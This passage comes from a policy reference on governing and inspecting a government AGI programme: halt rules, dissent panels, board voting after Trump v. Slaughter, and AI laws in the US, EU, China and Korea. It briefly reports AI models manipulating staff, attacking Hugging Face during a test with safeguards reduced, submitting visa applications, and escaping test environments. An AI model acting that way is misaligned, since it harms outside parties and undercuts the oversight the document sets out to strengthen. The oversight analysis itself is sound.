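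Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the list to name precise abilities and the tests that detect them. The level that requires a report should be well below the level that requires a pause, to give leaders time to act. Reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk-monitoring team, so that one manager could not easily hide bad news.

For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and the State Department now runs exercises that aim for under ten minutes. A secret project could publish the times from its own drills without revealing anything about its models.

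### Dissent under classification

Some concerns are too uncertain to set off an alarm, or are about a colleague's bad practice. Several US agencies let staff register dissent, but many of these channels only tell leaders about a disagreement. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a procedure that has to settle it, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for "differing professional opinions". A three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the case. The dissenter can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue for them, and can appeal against the decision. In an AGI project, internal auditors could sit on the panel, and contractors would need the same access to the procedure as government employees.

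This can work under classification, because panel members can hold the necessary clearances. Anonymity is harder to preserve, because a surrogate does little to hide a dissenter's identity if only six people have seen a test result. A manager who can have someone's clearance withdrawn can end their work on the project without formally dismissing them. A dissenter who loses the appeal may commit a crime by telling a journalist.

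US law gives whistleblowers uncertain protection. The US Office of Special Counsel has said it is "untested" whether the whistleblower statutes cover dissent channels. The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but such a danger is difficult to prove when experts disagree about whether it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

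Assessors will rarely see the dissents themselves, but they can ask how many people filed one each year, how many of those people were contractors, how many won, and how many still worked on the project a year later. If a project with thousands of staff has no dissents to report, its people probably don't trust the channel for filing them.

### Pauses and checkpoints

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. A senior colleague serving as duty officer, a rotating role, would carry out the order. The duty officer would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt would justify it in writing within about an hour. A credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official a few hours later, and only the board could make the final decision on whether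 to resume. The president could also order a halt through the duty officer, since the data centre should have no outside connection that would allow a remote shutdown.

She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. NASA's managers claimed to have a similar rule before the Columbia accident, but investigators found that it did not exist in practice. An assessor should therefore ask for the log of actual halts.

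An insider could commit sabotage by repeatedly raising false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but some researchers think a system could improve itself dangerously within hours. She thinks the cautious choice is an immediate halt that needs senior approval to last beyond an hour. Five one-hour false alarms a month would take up less than 1% of a continuous run's time, not counting the work of restarting it.

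The project would also stop at planned checkpoints: before and after pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), before any internal deployment, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, including an emergency plan, and the board would have to approve it by a supermajority. There is no model to test at the first checkpoint, so that safety case has to rely on forecasts from earlier models and on the strength of the containment.

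None of the four checkpoints clearly covers the start of a test for which a developer reduces its models' safeguards. This gap became apparent in 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during such a test. A state project should add a checkpoint there to confirm that containment is strong enough to hold a model with the dangerous ability being tested.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project could keep to one set of thresholds more easily than several competing companies can. She accepts, though, that fear of a foreign rival could tempt the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when its tests are inconclusive.

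### Who can overrule the board

The board is the most important of the seven features because it receives all the reports and safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it the legal power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power and using a model internally for specified kinds of research. Civilians with technical expertise would lead it. It would judge only whether a step was technically safe, leaving strategy and diplomacy to others, though she concedes that fear of a rival could influence its judgement of acceptable risk. Finding qualified members would be difficult. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and the project might already employ many of those who had.

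Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees the nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. A serious weakness in that model was already visible when her paper appeared in September 2025. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the board had lacked a full membership since before the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the chair's retirement in January 2025 left two members, one short of a quorum. Another term ended on 18 October, leaving one member (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). Under the defence authorisation act for the 2020 financial year, members in most cases cannot serve past their terms, so seats can empty if the president nominates nobody, according to Congress's auditors (GAO, *Defense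 Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported the auditors' warning that after a year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice".

Its staff carried on with evaluations, including one at a plutonium plant at Los Alamos. But a president can silence such a board without overruling it, because its power is to object, and work at the plants continues when it doesn't. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would instead have the power to give permission, so without a quorum the project could not lawfully begin its next large training run, and a president who wanted progress would have to fill the seats.

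The president might fill the project's oversight boards with people who always agree, or dismiss members who don't. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made dismissal much easier. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, the Court struck down that protection and held that the president must be able to remove at will the officers who exercise executive power on his behalf. A board that decides whether a government project may train a model would very probably exercise such power. The Court may have left room for an exception for bodies that exercise "no part of the executive power". A statute might therefore still protect the members of an advisory board from dismissal, but that board could not stop a training run.

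According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require Senate consent for appointments, a quorum for decisions, and a supermajority vote. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would lack. *Slaughter* may also affect the job security of ordinary civil servants, on which dissenters in a government project would depend.

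Whether those rules help would depend on their wording. Suppose a five-seat board needs a four-fifths majority to approve a training run, and three members support the run while two oppose it. If the law counts only the votes cast, the president can dismiss the two opponents and win by three votes to none. If the law requires four votes in favour however many members are in office, dismissing them gains nothing until the Senate has confirmed a replacement who votes yes. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act. If the project needs the board's approval, that would delay the project, which is safer than wrongly approving a run.

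The law differs in other countries, but the assessor still needs to know who can remove board members, how many votes an approval takes, and whether work stops when seats are empty. Voting rules help little where a single party's leadership appoints the board, the courts and the head of the programme.

### Audit, rival states and automated research

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separate teams for audit and risk monitoring. The auditors would check that the project follows its own rules and look for weaknesses in its methods, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one that oversaw spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction. At each checkpoint, the risk monitors would estimate the probability of each serious outcome if work went ahead. A 1983 National Research Council report warned that risk estimates become distorted when people mix them with decisions about what to tolerate. The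 report did not recommend separate staffs, for fear that they would stop talking to each other, but she thinks the stakes here justify separating them. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating these probabilities, but writing them down would let an auditor check later whether the team had been too optimistic about events such as escapes and thefts.

Another division would estimate how far rival states had got. It would have to be separate from the people building the model, since they could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The division would also prepare detailed plans for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese project reaching AGI first, the theft of model weights and an internal coup. If the project paused because of a catastrophic danger, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the United States tell China and ideally supply evidence that China could verify. That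 evidence would probably be secret, so the plan should specify who may release it.

A verification project would work on ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of whether a computation was permitted. Researchers are therefore studying controls built into the chips, such as licences that chips need in order to run, or limits on joining chips into large clusters. One report estimates that convincing prototypes of a more flexible version would take about 18 months of concerted work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes doing this work in a national laboratory outside the secret project, so that foreign researchers could join. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1988, when they tested seismic methods for checking a limit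 on nuclear tests.

Her last feature is a plan for using AI systems as researchers, with limits on their authority that the board must approve. She calculates that if these systems made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours of review to keep up. The sixteenfold growth that took a year in the earlier example would then take about twelve days, doubling every three days, and a quarterly report would be almost useless. She wants a fixed ceiling on the acceleration, which would force the project to slow down when its reviewers fell behind.

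### What has a company counterpart

| Feature of a state project | Nearest company counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and dissent | Anthropic's Risk Reports and anonymous reports of breaches | Secrecy law restricts where staff can go next |
| Pauses and checkpoints | Capability thresholds; OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches | A vote must approve each stage in advance |
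| Board | Company boards and safety committees | Its power comes from a statute |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Anthropic's yearly review of procedure | A separate team puts numbers on the risk |
| Estimates of rival states and crisis plans | None | Involves secret intelligence and diplomacy |
| Verification project | None | Serves agreements between governments |
| Plan for automated research | Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research | A fixed ceiling on acceleration |
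| Safeguards against an internal seizure of power | None that binds; Anthropic recommends some to the industry | The suspects may command the police and army |

The last row is not among the features Hastings-Woodhouse lists. She includes a coup among the crises to plan for and mentions emergency shutdowns and military intervention as responses, but otherwise leaves concentration of power out of her paper. Such responses would fail if the head of government led the coup, so controls must already be in place to stop any one person from copying the weights, changing whose instructions the model follows or switching off the record of its use.

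A company's customers, competitors and litigants gain by exposing its faults, and none of the seven features replaces them. A state could partly compensate by paying outside teams for each serious flaw they find.

### A project run by several governments

Forethought's draft for an international project addresses the problem of a leader who can dismiss his overseers by giving a share of control to governments he cannot dismiss. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

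The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its members had votes in proportion to their use of the system, and a private American company, COMSAT, managed it for 15 years. The AGI project would likewise leave daily decisions to the United States, which would hold 52% of the votes. Other countries would have real influence over only a few major decisions, which should make the project less bureaucratic and more acceptable to the US government.

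A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Each founding member could also shut down the data centres with a kill switch. Forethought suggests encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders so that any six could unlock them together, which would let any four block this. This protection is limited because running a model requires a decrypted copy somewhere in the machines, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. The kill switches are meant to cover that case, but Forethought admits that the United States might not accept them.

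The draft treaty printed in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is considerably weaker than the plan it is meant to implement. It omits the kill switches, the divided weights and the rule about six of the nine founders, and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders together 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, partly to companies, which could not vote. If companies bought all of that 23% and the treaty counted only votes that members could cast, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision alone. An assessor who relied on the plan's summary would credit it with checks that the legal text does not contain.

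The treaty also leaves more to the United States than Hastings-Woodhouse would leave to a project's leadership. Its list of major decisions includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and choosing the company that builds it, but not starting a new training run. A responsible scaling policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes, might adequately limit new training runs if its terms were strict. The treaty guards against a seizure of power better than her proposal does, because it would constrain the model's design to prevent loyalty to any single country or person.

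Forethought argues that a project run by several governments is less likely to end in autocracy than one run by a single government, since the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. But more participants could make secrets harder to keep and decisions slower. The note's author has become more hesitant about the idea since writing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

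### Ten items to grade

Each item below is a claim about the programme that an assessor can grade from 0 to 3 on the scale of evidence levels. A claim with several parts gets the grade of its weakest part.

| Item | Record that would earn a 2 |
|---|---|
| 1. Staff report on dangerous abilities at fixed intervals, after each set rise in effective compute, and whenever a test finds a listed ability | Dated reports that name the trigger and the recipients |
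| 2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once | A log of halts or drills, with times |
| 3. No model passes a checkpoint, including the start of a dangerous test, until a board has approved a safety case | The case and the vote, both dated before the work began |
| 4. The people directing the programme cannot turn the board's refusal into an approval by dismissing or replacing its members | A refusal that stood, with the membership before and after it |
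| 5. Staff and contractors can take a safety objection to a panel outside their chain of command, and appeal | Yearly counts of cases, outcomes and submitters who stayed |
| 6. A team that does not manage the risks estimates them at each checkpoint | Past estimates set beside what happened |
| 7. The programme limits how far AI systems may speed up its research | Measured acceleration, with hours of human review |
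| 8. People who do not build the models estimate rivals' progress and plan for a pause | Dated estimates and the results of an exercise |
| 9. The programme pays for work on verifying international limits | A budget, and results that foreign experts can examine |
| 10. No single person, including the head of government, can copy the weights, change whom the model obeys or switch off the logs | Access records and a failed attempt by a test team |

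Item 4 would be hard for an American project to satisfy after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but the project would still get a 1 if a published statute required votes from four of five Senate-confirmed board members. If the statute let the president fill empty seats without the Senate, the project would get a 0, however good the board's members were. A programme with a 0 on item 4 should get little credit for a high grade on item 3, since its leaders could replace the people whose approval item 3 records.

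## Who has the right to inspect a state programme

A programme cannot earn a 3 on any of these ten items unless somebody outside it can see the records. Its leaders can withdraw voluntary access when the results are bad, so an assessor needs to know who has a legal right to inspect the records. This means checking whether each law covers a government laboratory, a state-owned company and a private contractor working for the state. Legislators wrote most AI laws with companies in mind, and one definition or exclusion can exempt a public laboratory.

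### Laws of the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

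The act does not say whether a public body counts as a "person". American courts usually assume that the word excludes the government unless the legislature clearly included it. Even if the act clearly included public bodies, it generally could not bind a federal laboratory, because the US Constitution prevents a state from regulating the federal government's own operations without Congress's consent. A publicly funded laboratory may also have no revenue in the ordinary sense, so it would probably escape the heavier duties even if the act applied to it.

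Government ownership would not by itself exempt a Gulf or Chinese company from California law if the company trained a large enough model and did business in California.

A private contractor is still a frontier developer under SB 53 when it works for the government, but the act protects the public less in that case. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. For example, a company might build a classified version of its model for an intelligence agency under a contract that forbids it to disclose any test results for that version. The company's published framework would look the same as before, and a reader could not tell that the act no longer fully covered one of its models.

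California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but nobody can use the law to order a developer to stop training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a person as an individual, a company or another non-governmental organisation, which would exclude a public laboratory more plainly than California's wording does. It also exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research. Lawmakers have since rewritten much of the act to bring it closer to SB 53, so an assessor should use the definitions in the amended text. An assessor should also check who counts as a developer under Illinois' SB 315, whether it has a revenue threshold, and how it treats federal contracts before concluding that it gives any power over a public laboratory.

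### The European Union's exclusions

The EU AI Act uses a wider definition, under which a "provider" can be a company or a "public authority, agency or other body" that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model. A ministry that released a frontier model in Europe would therefore have the same basic duties as OpenAI. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to assess that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

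The act's exclusions remove much of this oversight. The act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion depends on the system's purpose rather than the type of entity involved, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. If a government also uses a military system for policing or disaster relief, the act applies, because the system is no longer used exclusively for those purposes.

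Another exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a third covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. These two matter more for a civilian AGI programme. A national institute could train a very capable model, test it for years and publish papers about it without having any duties to the regulator. Most of the duties would begin once it released the model, even as a free download.

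Use inside the institute falls between these cases. The act's preamble treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into its own system, unless the use is purely internal, is not essential to providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. An institute whose model only writes code for the next model could argue that this use meets all three conditions.

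Where the act applies, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission answers to no single member state, so it would count as an independent check on a national programme. But these powers concern a model's presence on the market, and would not let the Commission halt a government's training run in a defence laboratory.

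### The Pentagon's assessment team

The rules for assessing the American government's own models are in defence law. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the yearly act that authorises defence spending, sets out the Pentagon's main duty to examine the AI it uses. The Secretary of Defense had to set up an assessment team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, by 1 June 2026. The team must finish a standard framework covering performance, documentation, testing procedures, security and ethical principles by 1 June 2027. The department must use this framework to assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028.

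A system is major only if it meets three conditions. It must be part of an important information system or materially affect one. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or the department's ordinary functions. Congress also excluded any system "used solely for research, development, testing, or evaluation" that the department has not deployed for operational use.

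Suppose a Pentagon laboratory trains a model near the frontier, and 300 researchers use it to design its successor. The model falls outside the definition because it has too few users. Even if the laboratory doubled its staff, the model would still be excluded because it is used only for research. Yet a model deployed internally in this way could escape control or speed up its own development before anyone outside the laboratory had heard of it.

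Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) make the same objection in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. They say the exclusions arguably cover the frontier of the department's own work, where the stakes could be highest and monitoring hardest, and they want Congress to ask how the department will assess such systems. They add that Congress set no minimum standard of performance and left phrases such as "governance structures" undefined. The team must write guidelines on future models and rules for developing and testing them, so its framework might also cover research models, but nothing in section 1533 requires the department to assess those models.

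Every member of the team works for the department whose models it assesses. Congress's defence committees get a briefing within 30 days of each milestone, but the department doesn't have to publish anything. On this reference's scale, an assessment by the team could raise a safety measure to 2 but not to 3, because the Secretary of Defense appoints and can replace the assessors' superiors.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

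U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) addresses AGI by name. It requires the Pentagon to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must include the holders of 13 named posts, all within the department, such as the deputy heads of the armed services and the under secretaries for research and intelligence. The Secretary of Defense may add representatives of other defence bodies and of innovation centres.

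The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, from frontier models to brain-inspired chips, and find out whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. It must work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, and whether people could override it by technical or other means. The section requires guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical".

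Congress did not define AGI in the section, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the proposal. The committee can therefore choose its own definition, and a demanding one would let it conclude that the hard decisions are far off.

The Deputy Secretary must submit the committee's report to the defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified and that part must be published, but the Deputy Secretary may add a classified annex, and the law does not limit what goes into it. The Deputy Secretary, who also co-chairs the committee and signs its report, therefore has a large say in what the public may read. When the report appears, an assessor should look for a definition of AGI, any statement on whether the department trains general-purpose models itself, and the name of an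 official who could halt such work. If the published part deals only with adversaries and adoption, all three remain unknown.

The committee may also do very little. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, since the law requires one meeting every three months. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and it ceases to exist at the end of 2027. Its members are busy and may send subordinates. By 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the committee existed, but the department had no duty to announce it. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked the Secretary of Defense for a briefing on the plans within 60 days, which is probably the sort of pressure the committee needs.

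Even an active committee would only be a planning body. The law gives it no right to enter a laboratory, demand a test or stop a training run. Its remit covers only the Pentagon, so a project at the Department of Energy's laboratories would fall outside it.

Congress demanded more elsewhere in the same act. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in writing within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and give the reasons, although it may have a classified annex. Neither section 1533 nor section 1535 requires a similar notice when the department starts to train a frontier model. The drafts of the 2027 act that Basumallik and colleagues examined in July included provisions on reporting AI incidents within the department. If these provisions survive, Congress could start to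 learn of government accidents like those that companies disclosed in 2026.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 of the act also requires a security policy for all AI used in the Pentagon, addressing risks such as poisoned training data, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. Unlike section 1533, it has no 500-user threshold. Section 6603 calls for standards for testing AI in the intelligence agencies, with criteria that include safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. These standards are for common uses of AI, so they may not fit a one-off project to build something new.

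### The president's own rules

Presidents can set and change rules for the government's AI without Congress. The current rules are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June. It rescinded and replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its related guidance, so an assessor should not rely on the older documents.

Under the memorandum, defence and intelligence agencies are expected to buy most of their AI, but they have express permission to "develop AI technologies internally" when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The memorandum also requires testing and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials. These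 methods are to be published only "where appropriate". A classified annex was due within 90 days.

The memorandum ends with the usual clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. Its reviewers all work for the president, and it names no body that could examine an agency's model against the agency's wishes.

One provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier should not be able to switch off equipment in a battle, but the provision may also remove a check that exists today, because a contractor that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would need the government's permission to withdraw it.

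Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on companies' models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences. It also gives nobody access to the government's own models.

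### Auditors, inspectors general and committees

Older oversight bodies have broader powers than any of the new AI committees. They can examine a secret programme because their authority covers public money and public agencies, whatever the technology.

Most large US agencies have an inspector general, who can audit programmes, read internal records and take complaints from staff. But the president can dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without that notice, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The Secretary of Defense can also block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that involves intelligence or operational plans if he judges this necessary for national security, though Congress must be told. An inspector general's report is therefore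 useful evidence, but it is not an independent check when the head of the agency or the president backs the programme.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is better placed to inspect a state programme. The president appoints its head for a 15-year term but cannot dismiss them, because the office belongs to the legislature. *Trump v. Slaughter* does not change this, because it concerned officers who exercise executive power. The GAO can demand an agency's records, sue for them and publish what it finds. But it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and the White House can block a suit for certain other records by certifying that their release would do too much harm. The GAO could therefore audit an AGI programme in the Department of Energy much more easily than one in an intelligence agency.

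Two committees of Congress, one in each chamber, are the main overseers of intelligence matters. The law requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed". They also draft the bills that authorise the agencies' spending, such as the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which covers agencies across the government. The president cannot dismiss the committees' members, and Congress can end a programme by refusing to fund it.

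For the most secret military programmes, however, the Secretary of Defense can waive the normal reports and inform only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee. These people may have no technical staff cleared to help them. If they learned that a model had escaped from its test environment, they could object in private, but they could not easily persuade colleagues to cut off money for a project they had never heard of. An assessor should give a 3 for congressional oversight only if a committee has published a finding on the particular safety measure, because the committee's existence shows only that somebody could have inspected it.

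### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The name can mislead because, as *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) reports, an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. An American budget line for "SI" may therefore pay for an ordinary chatbot and, like the ambiguous Chinese phrase, does not prove an AGI goal.

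Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. The accord does not prescribe a testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, so each company chooses its own method and auditor.

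At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the administration set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. These promises are specific enough for an outsider to check whether each company has appointed somebody, but they do not oblige any company to publish the auditor's findings.

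The accord does not bind the government's own development, even though the president signed it. It calls for internal controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A national laboratory also has no board of directors to form a committee. A signatory that builds a model for the Pentagon has still promised to have its controls audited, but its auditor would need a security clearance, which the government can refuse.

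Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to the Hindustan Times, its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research under secretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants.

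The force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. By then the force must report to Trump and his chief of staff on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. It has also commissioned the president's science advisers to carry out a study, part of which concerns "model control and accountability". Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

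Most of what is reported about Trump's AI task force concerns companies. Its leaders warned AI firms that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Stan reports that its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael's committee will design a way for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

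The force's remit is broad enough for it to recommend rules for the government's own models, but its leaders would be poor inspectors of them. Clayton heads the intelligence agencies, and NSPM-11 makes him partly responsible for speeding up their use of AI. Michael's job is to maintain the US military's technological superiority, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and his post also gives him a seat on the AGI steering committee. Trump told the force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, so, like the Atomic Energy Commission, it has to promote what it oversees. It also has no power of its own to halt a federal project.

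### China's registration system

China regulates generative AI mainly when a service reaches the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can require providers to explain their training data and algorithms, and can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation. The administration publishes lists of registered services, but not the full test results.

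A state-owned developer that offers a public chatbot must register like any other developer. But the measures do not apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. BIGAI or a military laboratory could therefore build an agent for its own research without registering it. Registration is also weak evidence about catastrophic risks, such as whether a model can help to design a pathogen, because the tests concentrate on matters like forbidden political content, discrimination and unreliable answers.

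Research institutes in China must follow ethics review rules that took effect in December 2023. Institutions doing sensitive AI research must set up ethics committees, and some projects, such as those to develop highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety, also need a review by outside experts. These reviews examine more of a laboratory's work than registration does. However, the institution's own committee conducts the first review, and the outside experts' findings are not normally public.

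The national AI Safety Governance Framework covers the dangers that registration largely leaves out. A standards committee, TC260, published the first version in 2024 and a second, which discusses loss of control, in September 2025. The framework is guidance, so nobody can punish a developer for ignoring it unless regulators turn its contents into binding rules. Those regulators would answer to the same party leadership as the state's laboratories. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so its approval could not raise a state programme's measure above 2.

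### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, defines AI business operators to include state bodies as well as companies, organisations and individuals. The developer of the state-funded frontier model would therefore have to comply whatever share of it the government owned. The law exempts AI used only for national defence or security and leaves the details to a presidential decree.

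Korea's strictest safety duties start at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold California uses. A developer above it must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, keep a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Whether the Korean project will reach this threshold depends on its computing power. With 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 after about 29 days and reach 10^26 after about 290. A developer could therefore build a very capable model and stay below the Korean threshold, so an assessor should ask for the planned number of operations before relying on these duties.

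The ministry can investigate a developer and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The act also requires the ministry to promote the AI industry, and the state may own part of the developer. The assessor should therefore look for a body outside the ministry, such as the National Assembly or the state auditors, that has seen the same safety results.

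### What each inspector can see and do

| Mechanism | Does it reach a government developer? | Who sees the information? | Is it published? | Can the inspector stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not; contractors yes, with exceptions | State emergency office and attorney general | Frameworks yes; incident reports mostly no | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, except for defence, security and research | European Commission | Partly | It can order a model off the market |
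| Pentagon assessment team (section 1533) | Yes, but not systems used only for research | The Pentagon; defence committees get briefings | No duty to publish | No |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (section 1535) | It plans for the Pentagon and does not inspect | The Pentagon and defence committees | Yes, except a classified annex | No |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, in defence and intelligence | Agency heads and the White House | Partly | Only through the chain of command |
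| Inspectors general | Yes | The agency and Congress | Often, with secrets removed | No |
| GAO | Yes, with gaps for intelligence | Congress | Usually | No |
| Intelligence and defence committees | Yes; sometimes only a few members | Members and cleared staff | Seldom | Only if Congress cuts the money |
| White House accord | No | The company, its auditor and its board | No duty to publish | Only the company itself |
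| Super Intelligence Force | No power to inspect one | The president and his staff | Unclear | No |
| China's registration of AI services | Only if it serves the public | Cyberspace Administration | A list of services | It can suspend the service |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, except for defence and security | Science ministry | No general duty | It can order a violation to stop |

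## What outsiders can test and measure without permission

Few of those inspectors could enter a government's AI laboratory without an invitation. But anyone with enough chips can test a model whose weights a programme has released. A programme that trains on tens of thousands of chips also needs suppliers, a large building and a power supply, which are hard to hide.

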